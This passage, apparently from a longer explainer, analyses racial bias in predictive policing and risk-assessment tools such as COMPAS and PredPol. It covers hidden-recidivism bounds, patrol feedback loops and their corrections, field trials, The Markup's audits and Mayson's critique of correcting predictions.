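| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

The gaps in error rates would remain even at the most favourable end of each range. They also can't both shrink, because the gap in false positives would narrow only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the gap in missed reoffenders only if it had flagged more than 52%. If it flagged them at the same rate as the white reoffenders whom police caught, the true false positive rate for white defendants would be 16%, and 77% of the white defendants it flagged would have reoffended. Northpointe's defence, that a flag meant much the same for both races, would then fail too. An existing tool can therefore still fail every fairness criterion when base rates are equal, even though equal base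 rates remove the mathematical conflict between the criteria.

Unequal policing can help explain why bias remains after a model passes a fairness test, because it affects the features the model uses. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models tools that add up marks on a person's record, such as arrests and missed court dates. It assumes that two groups have equal rates of violence, but that police watch one more closely, so its non-violent members collect more marks. A tool that flags everyone above a certain count then raises more false alarms in that group, and a smaller share of its flags there are correct. This can happen even if the outcome labels contain no errors, although the paper's model is simplified and treats the marks as independent.

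Fogliato and colleagues found that calibration was easier to overturn. COMPAS passed a standard test of whether each score corresponded to the same re-arrest rate for both races. It would fail that test if 20 white defendants had reoffended without being caught and all of them had a score of 8. If the uncaught white reoffenders at each score could number no more than a tenth of those caught, 30 would be enough to make it fail.

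COMPAS's true accuracy was also uncertain. Its measured AUC was about 0.69 for white defendants, but if 5% of them had reoffended without being caught, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% had, it could be anywhere from 0.51, almost no better than guessing, to 0.84. These ranges are consistent with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's view that fairness need not reduce real accuracy, but they are equally consistent with a loss.

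The method can also cast doubt on a finding of bias. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a tool the researchers built appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. This could be explained if 1,001 white offenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being arrested. Lowering white offenders' scores would widen the racial gap in scores, and may correct an error that exists only in the arrest records.

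Adjusting a model to imperfect labels can still be worthwhile. Fogliato and colleagues compared COMPAS and an ordinary model with two models adjusted for equal opportunity, all set to flag about 30% of defendants. For COMPAS and the ordinary model, the true error rates could not be equal even if as many as 20% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, whichever defendants those were. For the adjusted models, the rates could be equal once that share passed 8%. In the example of G and H, the adjustment created a small inequality where there had been none, but in Broward County the measured gap was large enough that reducing it probably helped.

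### What the bounds can rule out

Bounds of this kind can show that a conclusion holds for every possible pattern of hidden offending up to a stated amount, or that a small amount would overturn it, but they don't measure how much hidden offending there is. Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate this from the COMPAS data by assuming that the highest-risk people in each group were certain to reoffend, so any shortfall in their re-arrests had to be offences that police missed. One version estimated that police missed 12% to 18% of white reoffenders, depending on the model used, and another put the share at about 55%. The researchers attribute these results to unrealistic assumptions and poor predictions, so α still has to come from an outside benchmark.

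An analyst also has to decide which group has more hidden offenders. For drug offences, it makes sense to place them among White defendants. For robbery and assault, the FBI data showed that police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, which would put more hidden offenders among Black defendants. The formulas work for each group separately, so an analyst can allow for hidden offenders in both, but the ranges of possible values may then overlap too much to tell which group the tool treats worse.

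The extreme values are unlikely, because they require the tool to have flagged all the hidden recidivists or none of them. An added assumption can narrow the range. If police are equally likely to miss flagged and unflagged reoffenders within a group, the true positive rate in the records is correct and the false positive rate has a single solution:

true FPR = (measured FPR − ρ × TPR) ÷ (1 − ρ)

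Here ρ is the share who reoffended among people who were not re-arrested. For group G, ρ is 100 ÷ 900, and the formula converts the measured 24.4% back to 20%. If the assumption is wrong, the formula will give an equally precise but incorrect result.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated these calculations so that analysts can change an assumption without deriving new formulas. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others to see which ones drive the result. Their software reproduced the COMPAS bounds and can also analyse label bias and selection bias together. When they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing in a standard income dataset, a model trained to satisfy equalised odds could violate it by the largest amount possible. This is a worst case, but crime records often have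 gaps much larger than 5%.

Across 14 datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found that tests based on predictive value were the most fragile and demographic parity the most robust. Demographic parity is robust because it compares only the share of each group that a tool flags, not what those people went on to do. A police force could therefore verify it with far more confidence than equal error rates, but would not learn from it how many of the people flagged were innocent.

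## Preventing the model's deployments from skewing new data

The fairness tests described so far treat crime records as fixed, but police add to them every day. When police use a place-based tool's predictions to decide where to patrol, they record the offences they find there, and the tool then learns from those records. This *feedback loop* could bias later records even if a developer had corrected the original ones perfectly.

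The loop works mainly through discovered incidents, because residents can report crimes wherever the patrols are.

### How PredPol scores a square

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the formula behind PredPol:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted number of crimes per day in square n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, reflects whatever makes the square persistently risky. The program estimates it from the previous 365 days of records. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. Each crime sets off θ more on average, and ω controls how quickly the boost fades.

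Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.1 crimes a day, with θ at 0.3 and ω at 0.2. A new crime raises the prediction by 0.06, to 0.16. Half of that boost disappears within three and a half days, and nearly all of it within three weeks. But the crime stays in the data for a year and can raise the estimated background rate during that time. The formula has no term for patrols, so an extra record has the same effect whether more crime took place or an officer spent more time there.

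In a trial in Los Angeles, the software selected the 20 highest-scoring squares in each police division. The list changed slowly. In the Southwest Division, 97% of the squares were on the list again the next day, and 62% were on it 30 days later. Crime tends to stay in the same places, so this doesn't prove there was a feedback loop. But if the ranking was wrong, officers could keep going to the wrong squares for weeks.

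### Two areas and one officer

To find out where such a loop leads, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to two areas and one officer. They represented the crime records as coloured balls in an urn:

1. Put one ball in the urn for each past record, red for one area and black for the other.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour and put the ball back.
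3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

The model is generous to the police, because it assumes that the officer's chance of finding a crime matches the area's true crime rate.

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the urn starts with 100 balls for A's records and 200 for B's. The officer goes to A on about a third of days and finds about a third of the new crimes there, so the new records roughly repeat the old proportion, however long the process continues. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for shares. Its shape depends only on the starting numbers. With 100 and 200 balls, A's share will usually settle between 28% and 39%. With one ball for each district, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the officer chose the district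 by tossing a fair coin instead, the new records would eventually show that the two had equal crime.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in a quieter area and an 11% chance in a busier one. If the busier area gets a share b of the patrols, its share of new records is:

0.11b ÷ (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

When the busier area gets 50% of patrols, it produces 52.4% of new records, and when it gets 90%, it produces 90.8%. Its share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so it is assigned still more patrols. In the long run, all patrols go to the busier area, although a proportionate split would give it only 52.4%.

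This result doesn't establish how long the process takes. If each area starts with 100 records and chance is ignored, the busier area won't receive two-thirds of patrols until police have made about 307,000 records. With rates of 10% and 20%, it reaches two-thirds after 600 records and 90% after 9,000. Discarding old records can speed up the process because the original balance then counts for less. PredPol, for example, uses only the past year's data.

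### Mixing in victims' reports

Most police records come from reports by the public, so Ensign and colleagues added reported incidents, which arrive from both areas every day no matter where the officer goes. They assumed that these reports also match the true crime rates.

Suppose the true rates are 10% in the quieter area and 20% in the busier one, and the model gives discovered and reported incidents a weight of one-half each. If the quieter area gets a share x of the patrols, the average weight of new records per day is:

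- quieter area: 0.05x from discoveries + 0.05 from reports
- busier area: 0.10(1 − x) from discoveries + 0.10 from reports

The split stops changing when the quieter area's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

(0.05x + 0.05) ÷ (0.25 − 0.05x) = x

This simplifies to x² − 4x + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, or 26.8%. The quieter area has a third of the crime, so a proportionate split would give it 33.3% of patrols. It gets about a fifth less than that.

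The same calculation with other weights shows how much depends on the kind of record:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols to the quieter area | Proportionate share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 26.8% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 8.9% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 33.3% |

At a weight of 10%, discovered incidents make up about 6% of the records in this example, roughly the share of crime reports made by police at the scene. A tool trained mostly on victims' reports of burglary should therefore have a weak feedback loop, while one trained on drug arrests should have a strong one. This supports PredPol's argument for using crimes that victims report, although many of its clients also entered incidents that officers had recorded.

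If the two areas have equal crime and residents report it equally often, even a small weight on reports will eventually bring the patrols to an even split. But reporting is rarely equal, as the Bogotá study found. If residents of B report twice as often as residents of A, the patrols will settle at one-third for A and two-thirds for B, even though officers in both areas find crime at the same rate.

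### Adjusting for where police were sent

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to count each discovered incident in inverse proportion to the chance that police were sent there:

weight of a discovered incident = 1 ÷ chance that police were sent to that area

Suppose two areas have the same 10% crime rate, and a model sends an officer to one on 90% of days and to the other on the remaining 10%. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Dividing each count by the share of days the officer visited that area (90 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1) gives 100 for both. Survey statisticians use the same method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

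The version that Ensign and colleagues tested discards records instead of weighting them. When an officer finds a crime, the method draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. In the example, this discards about 90% of incidents from the heavily patrolled area and 10% from the other, leaving about nine from each. Reported incidents do not need this correction, but reports from the area without the officer must count in full.

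The researchers tested the remedy with the data from Lum and Isaac's Oakland study. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) with the runner-up (379), and then with a randomly chosen area that had only 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 incidents a day in the top area, 2.82 in the runner-up and 2.36 in the random area. In proportion to these estimates, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. When the urn model used only discovered incidents, it sent almost every patrol to the top area within 1,000 simulated days. With the remedy, the split approached the correct figures, even when the starting records were 609 to 7.

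The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm for a simulated year, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the remedy, its patrol split varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct figure, whereas with the remedy it stayed around that figure but still fluctuated. They changed only the records that went into the algorithm, so a police force could in principle apply the remedy without access to a vendor's code.

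The force would need to know the chance of a patrol in every square, and that chance could not be zero. Ensign and colleagues met both conditions by choosing each day's area at random, with probability proportional to predicted crime. PredPol doesn't choose its list of 20 squares at random. Officers may still pass through the square ranked 21st on other business, but the software has no data on how often. A force could estimate this from location data, or reserve some patrols for randomly chosen squares. Mohler and colleagues' 2015 paper suggests adding patrol times and locations to the model to "close the feedback loop". Where patrols are rare, the weights also become unstable, because a single incident in a square with a 1% chance of a patrol would count as 100.

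The remedy also requires records that distinguish discovered incidents from reported ones, and discoveries must rise in proportion to patrols. If doubling the patrols uncovers only one and a half times as many crimes, dividing by the chance of a patrol will overcorrect. The urn model assumes that crime rates stay constant and that patrols don't deter crime.

Even if all these conditions hold, the remedy corrects only for how often police go to a place. Suppose A and B have equal crime and equal patrols, but officers in B search twice as many people on each visit and so record 200 offences to A's 100. The unadjusted loop would eventually send every patrol to B. The adjusted loop would settle at one-third of patrols in A and two-thirds in B, which is the same bias as in the original records.

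The adjustment likewise doesn't remove bias from unequal reporting. If officers find crime at a daily rate of 10% in both districts, but residents report it at 5% in A and 10% in B, an adjusted model that weights discoveries and reports equally will give A 43% of patrols instead of 50%. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail when discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rates.

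A developer could limit the skew in new data by restricting patrols directly. The penalised Indianapolis model, for example, could stop a feedback loop from concentrating patrols on one racial group, but not from concentrating them on a few of each group's neighbourhoods.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The simulations depend on assumptions about what officers do in a predicted square. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler instead analysed arrests from real patrols during PredPol's trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, from November 2011 to January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

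Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst independently mapped squares 500 feet across where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They patrolled the squares whenever they had time between other duties.

The racial make-up of arrests was almost the same under both maps. In the Southwest Division, Black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Latino people made up 69% of arrests in Foothill and 57% in North Hollywood under either map. Total arrests in each division also did not differ significantly between the two maps.

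Inside the selected squares, however, arrests were much more common on algorithm days.

| Division | Arrests in the analyst's squares | Arrests in the algorithm's squares | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

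Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's greater accuracy, since its squares also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were lower in Foothill and did not differ significantly in the other two divisions. Their explanation is reasonable, but if officers discovered some of those crimes while on patrol, extra patrols would have raised both arrests and recorded crimes, and the ratio could understate the patrols' effect on arrests.

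The test for racial differences inside the squares was also weak because there were so few arrests. In Southwest, the number of Black people arrested in the squares rose from 71 to 158, and their share of arrests there rose from 70% to 76%. Across the three divisions, the researchers found no statistically significant link between race and the type of map, but that doesn't rule out a modest effect.

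The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it could not show whether either was fair. If both unfairly sent officers to the same communities, the arrests would look similar under both. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial also could not detect a feedback loop. The type of map changed from day to day, but all the records went into the same police database, and the algorithm retrained on it every morning. Any distortion from algorithm days would therefore have carried over into analyst days. The model also used property crimes that victims usually report, so any loop should be weak. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for models trained on arrests or on offences that leave more to officers' discretion.

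### When patrols reduce the records

Patrols can also reduce the number of recorded crimes by deterring crime. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols guided by the algorithm's map reduced crime by an estimated 7.4% at average patrol levels, while those guided by the analysts' map had no statistically significant effect. The difference between the two was too uncertain to show that the algorithm's map prevented more crime.

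Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied what happened inside PredPol's squares in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the squares officers received. The software kept producing a list under the old settings in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with squares on the old list that they no longer received.

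Sending officers to a square reduced serious property and violent crimes by about three per 1,000 squares per shift, from an average of about nine. Reports of shots fired rose, and there was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents did too. Jabri points out that the direction of the feedback loop therefore depends on the type of crime. This police force trained the model on both robberies and reports of shots fired, so a patrol that deters robbery lowers the square's future score, while one that leads to more reports of gunfire raises it.

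Deterrence creates a different problem for the urn model's remedy. If patrols halve the number of robberies in a square, its records will show the robbery rate with police present. If the model treats the fall as a lower underlying risk, its predictions may lead police to withdraw the patrols that caused it.

Jabri's results on race were less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. In the squares and the blocks around them, arrests of white people for serious violence fell, but there was no matching fall for Black people. There was also weaker evidence that patrols led to more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the estimates measure the effect of telling them to patrol a square.

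### Does the model or the data create hot spots?

Akpinar and colleagues attributed the errors in Bogotá to the data, not the model. But Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that PredPol's model can create a biased feedback loop from unbiased data. The model assumes that one crime makes another nearby more likely, so they tested it on crime without that pattern.

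One simulation scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that every square had the same underlying risk. Police initially recorded about 30% of crimes in each square. Each day, the squares with higher predictions received more police, who recorded a larger share of the crimes there. By day 48, the squares had separated into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one. Squares that had a few extra crimes by chance drew more officers, whose additional records kept the predictions high after the increase had passed. In some runs, this feedback loop was visible by day 10.

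When Chapman and colleagues removed the records generated by police patrols, the hot spots did not form, and the algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background. The squares also did not diverge when residents reported more of the crime and police presence added less to the records. This agrees with the urn model, in which giving reports more weight weakens the feedback loop.

These results do not support blaming the model alone. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* points out that the hot spots disappeared when the police records were removed from the data, even though the model stayed the same. The loop needs both a model that treats more records as more crime and patrols that produce more records. A developer can break it by changing either one, for example by training only on victims' reports.

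It is unclear how strong the effect would be in a real city. In one of Chapman and colleagues' settings, the average square had ten crimes a day, far more than a real block is likely to have. When the researchers used lower numbers based on English police data, the loop was weaker, but recorded crime had little connection with true crime, and they called the results inconclusive.

### PredPol and ordinary hot-spot maps in Baltimore

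Police forces that stop using PredPol may go back to ordinary hot-spot maps, which also rely on past records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* tests whether those maps have the same problem. It simulates 300 days of patrols, starting on 1 January 2019, and draws on 207,447 crimes that Baltimore police recorded between 2019 and 2022.

They compared PredPol with two versions of a standard method that places a smooth bump on the map for each past crime and adds the bumps together. One version used the previous month of records and the other about a year. Neither gave recent crimes extra weight.

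The eight settings combined three choices:

- 40 or 400 officers
- all types of crime, or aggravated assault only
- records of the crimes that officers detected, or those plus a random 40% of all crimes to represent reports from the public

The researchers ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results. On the first day, each method used all the earlier records. After that, it received records only of crimes that simulated officers detected or residents reported. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two had 75%, and three had 87.5%.

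Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also produced the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. The one-month map spread police least evenly between neighbourhoods in every setting. A city that replaced PredPol with such a map to reduce bias could therefore make the bias worse, at least at first.

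PredPol's advantage might not last, however, because its bias grew in more settings.

| Number of settings, out of eight, in which bias grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, although the one-month map's racial gap in police share usually changed faster. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. The researchers suggest that PredPol and the one-year map might swap ranks in a longer simulation.

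The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the model used. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When it used all crimes, they moved towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac's drug data from Oakland might suggest. PredPol then often gave mainly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton a larger share of police than of crime, although it did the same to Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

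This shift explains why some racial gaps shrank. If Black neighbourhoods start with more police, and patrols then move towards white ones, the gap narrows until the two are equal, then widens in the other direction. A developer who stopped the simulation near that point could mistake a growing bias for a successful correction.

The detection rule probably exaggerates the feedback loop. It gives a single officer an even chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, including a burglary inside a building, whereas real police discover only a small share of the crimes they record. The researchers acknowledge that they did not account for patrols deterring crime, and that detection may also depend on how alert officers are.

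The study also cannot show how much of the shift towards white neighbourhoods came from the feedback loop. The simulation used real crimes, whose locations changed between January and October, and the researchers kept it to 300 days partly because such changes become harder to separate from feedback over time. They did not run a version in which every crime entered the records regardless of where officers went. Comparing the two would show how much of the shift in patrols came from changes in where crime occurred and how much from the model's earlier deployments.

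## Judging whether a corrected model may be used

The officials who decide whether a police force or court will use one of these tools rarely build it themselves. They have to accept or refuse a finished model that its developer claims to have corrected for bias.

The usual evidence that a corrected model works is a test on *held-out* records. For example, the developer trains the model on four years of records and reports how well it predicts the fifth. This catches programming mistakes and models that have merely memorised their training data. It can't reveal a bias that runs through all five years, because the same patrols and reporting habits also produced the fifth year's records.

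A good correction may look like a loss of accuracy, because a model that repeats the bias will match the held-out records better. But a low score doesn't prove that the correction worked, since a model that predicted at random would also score low.

### Evidence to ask for

An official should therefore ask how well the tool predicts an outcome that is measured without police data. For burglary this could be a local victim survey, and for serious violence it could be hospital records of assault injuries. The developer must not have used the same data to make the correction. Suppose a survey estimates that police record 10% of crimes in area A and 20% in area B. If the developer divides the recorded counts by those rates, the corrected totals will agree with the survey even if the survey is wrong. Testing the tool on a held-back half of the survey helps only a little, because both halves share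 any fault in the questions, so a second source is better.

The developer should also report results for a range of recording rates and show where the decision changes. For A and B, it changes when one's recording rate is twice the other's. Patrol hours and surveys of residents may show whether a difference that large is plausible. If the patrol plan makes sense only within a narrow range of rates that nobody can confirm, the official has a good reason to refuse the tool.

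A simulation can test what happens after a corrected model is launched. It should use the local street map, patrol numbers and reporting rates, because results from one city may not hold in another. In the Baltimore simulation, even the direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the model used. The developer should also run a version in which every crime is recorded no matter where officers go, which the Baltimore study lacked. A bad result is a strong reason to refuse the model, but a good result is a weaker reason to approve it, because the developer chose the assumptions about how officers behave.

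A flawed tool may still be better than the practice it would replace, so the official needs to compare the two on the same days or the same defendants. Amsterdam could not make this comparison in its pilot because Smart Check fully replaced caseworkers' screening. One inexpensive method is a silent trial, in which the tool makes predictions while officers or judges carry on as before. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they can't deter crime or lead to new records.

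Before the launch, the official should also write down what would end the tool's use: a measure, a limit, a date for checking and the name of the person who can switch the tool off. The measure should not depend on crime records. It could be patrol hours per resident or the share of each group that the tool flags. The check also has to include enough people to distinguish a real gap from chance. If a tool's long-run flag rate is 15% in two groups, and the official checks 400 people from each, chance alone could produce a gap of about five percentage points. With 1,600 people from each group, that figure falls to about two and a half points. A breach of the limit does not prove bias, but the tool should be suspended while somebody finds the cause.

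### The audit of PredPol's predictions

The 2021 investigation of PredPol by The Markup and Gizmodo is an example of a check that needs only a tool's predictions and census data. The reporters found the predictions on an unprotected storage server linked from a page on the Los Angeles Police Department's website, and downloaded more than seven million of them, covering 70 jurisdictions. They kept only US police agencies with at least six months of data, and only predictions from the dates when each agency was a customer. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies.

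The Markup assigned each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. The reporters then compared the residents of the most-targeted and least-targeted 5% of block groups with those of the whole jurisdiction.

| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
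|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

These are minimum counts that allow for error in the census estimates. In 27 jurisdictions, households with incomes of $45,000 or less were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas.

Block groups are much larger than PredPol's squares, so the reporters looked more closely at 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of the 46 with white majorities, the predictions fell most often on blocks with a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents. The method could also overstate how much the predictions targeted white residents. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks and sports fields in affluent white areas, and the analysis attributed them to nearby residents.

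In all eleven departments that released arrest data, the most-targeted areas already had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, but arrests there were no more common when PredPol had predicted a crime than when it hadn't. The software seems to have directed officers to places where they were already making arrests. Little is known about whether officers followed its predictions, because only two departments released data on visits to the predicted squares, and one of them released just two days of it.

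PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one department created duplicate shifts by mistake, and that the files for at least 20 others included test predictions made after those departments stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed predictions from outside the contract dates and offered to let him check those dates. MacDonald instead offered them free use of the software on public crime data, and stopped replying when they declined.

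The audit had no benchmark for crime, so it could show whose neighbourhoods the software singled out but not why. Any of the 38 agencies could have made the same comparison from its own predictions. According to The Markup, 13 responded to its questions, and only one agency, Elgin, expressed concern about the disparities.

### An accidental silent trial in Plainfield

The reporters later tested the accuracy of the company's predictions in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. By then the company had renamed itself Geolitica. Its software made 23,760 predictions for the city's police between 25 February and 18 December 2018, each for one type of crime in one square during a shift of just over 11 hours. Officers visited only 129 of the predicted squares during the predicted shift, and police officials said even those visits were coincidences, because the department never used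 the software to direct patrols.

This made a fair test possible. If officers had gone to the squares and found nothing, nobody could have known whether the prediction was wrong or their presence had prevented a crime. For The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), reporters excluded the squares that officers had visited and compared the rest with crime reports. They counted a match if the predicted type of crime took place during the shift and inside a slightly enlarged square.

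| Predicted crime | Predictions | Share that matched a reported crime | Reported crimes that the software predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All types | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

Including the visited squares made no significant difference. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

The success rates are tiny partly because the software made so many predictions. It issued 80 a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day, so even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. The share of crimes predicted, about 10%, is more informative, but it also needs a baseline for comparison.

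The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A rough calculation suggests it did better than that, at least for violence. Plainfield covers about six square miles. If robberies and assaults were spread evenly over the city and the day, a randomly placed square would match one about once in 2,100 predictions, compared with about once in 180 for the software. For burglary, the software did perhaps two to four times better than chance.

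Beating chance is easy, though, because crime clusters. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crimes over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A map of last year's robberies would also beat chance, and so would an experienced officer. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. To find out whether Plainfield's software was worth the money, someone would have had to test the same number of squares chosen from an ordinary map of past crimes.

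The check also doesn't settle whether the tool was biased. The reporters compared its predictions with reported crime, as developers do in a held-out test, and Plainfield's reports don't show whether a resident or an officer on patrol made each one. A tool corrected for unequal reporting might have scored even lower.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that Geolitica's software cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police doubted that the department had used it much, "if at all". But Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant, since retired, who praised the software because a robbery happened ten feet from a predicted square. With 80 predictions a day for ten months, some such near misses were almost certain, so an official should give these stories no weight.

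Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own product, but said it had not bought the code that made the predictions. An official who approves a tool should therefore ask for a new test whenever the supplier replaces the tool's model.

### Mayson's case against correcting predictions

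In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that developers who try to correct these tools are working on the wrong problem. In her account, all prediction assumes that past patterns will continue unless somebody intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate prediction of arrest will give Black people higher risks, whether the difference came from policing or from offending.

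A judge who estimates risk without a computer usually considers the same criminal history as the tools do, and is also mostly guessing at future arrests. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror, which is precise when an algorithm predicts and cloudy when a person does. Removing the algorithm leaves the inequality in place and makes it harder to see, because nobody can inspect a judge's reasoning as they can inspect a formula. The same applies to a patrol officer, whose sense of where crime happens comes from years of being sent to particular streets. If the officers in Elgin were right that their predictions resembled the software's, they had little reason to buy the software, but also little reason to think their own judgement was less biased.

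Mayson concedes that the evidence favoring algorithms over people is not conclusive. In one study, untrained volunteers predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS. Algorithms can also do damage on a larger scale than people can, and officials may trust algorithms too much because these tools look scientific.

Mayson also finds equalising error rates unsatisfactory, because it requires equal treatment for people who will have the same outcome, and nobody knows who those people are when the decision is made.

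Good independent estimates of recording rates would make correction possible, so the claim that every prediction repeats an unequal past is too strong if it means that no correction can work. Mayson allows for this, but objects that without such estimates, data adjusted to match a preferred picture reflect neither the records nor anything that can be shown to be true. Mayson also proposes a limit that an official could adopt. If no data fairly represent serious crime, courts have no basis for predicting it, and they should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count.

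Where the data are good enough, Mayson would change how the state responds to a high score. Risk is a matter of probability, often produced by poverty and other disadvantages, and unlike guilt it does not justify punishment. The state should by default offer support, such as help with whatever makes a person likely to fail, and detain only those who pose an acute threat. A higher false positive rate among Black defendants would matter less if a false positive meant an unneeded offer of help. Mayson admits that there is very little evidence about which measures reduce an individual's risk, but adds that this is as true of electronic monitoring as of support.

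Two American examples show how much the response to a prediction matters. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it forecast would offend and sent deputies to check on them. The Tampa Bay Times, whose investigation The Markup summarises, counted more than 12,500 checks and reported that at least one in ten people on the list were minors. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, which combines crime data with land-use data, and found that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

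Using a biased score to offer support reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. If a city offered help to everyone with a recorded drug offence, it would reach twice as many people in B as in A, and offenders in A with the same needs would go without help. That is still a much smaller injustice than detaining people in B twice as often.

### Bans and supervised use

Supporters of a ban can argue that little of the evidence needed to judge a correction exists. Many offences have no independent count by neighbourhood, so nobody can show that a correction worked. Police may refuse to release the useful data they hold, as most agencies did when The Markup made more than 100 records requests. Defendants are no better informed, and Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers called the lack of information a "fundamental hurdle" to a fair defence. Mayson reports that in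 August 2018 more than a hundred civil rights organisations declared that courts should not use risk tools in pretrial decisions at all.

They can also argue that the benefits, unlike the harms, are uncertain. None of the 38 departments in the PredPol audit could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction, although this is weak evidence against a product meant to deter crime. Sending officers to the wrong place wastes their time and can also harm the people they stop. The Markup cites research in which boys whom police stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later.

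The case for supervised use is that if predictive tools were banned, commanders and judges would still rely on predictions from the same records to decide where to send patrols and whom to detain. In the Baltimore simulation, one common alternative to PredPol, a map of the previous month's crimes, spread police less evenly than PredPol did. Unlike officers' hunches, a tool's predictions also leave a record that others can examine, and reporters could count 5.9 million of them by neighbourhood.

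Supervision has to include recording how staff respond to the scores, as well as having a person look at them. Mayson cites two studies in which racial disparities came from people's responses to the scores rather than from the scores themselves. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations PredPol chose and more than an hour at some others. Without a record of such choices, a supervisor can't tell whether the tool or the staff caused a disparity.

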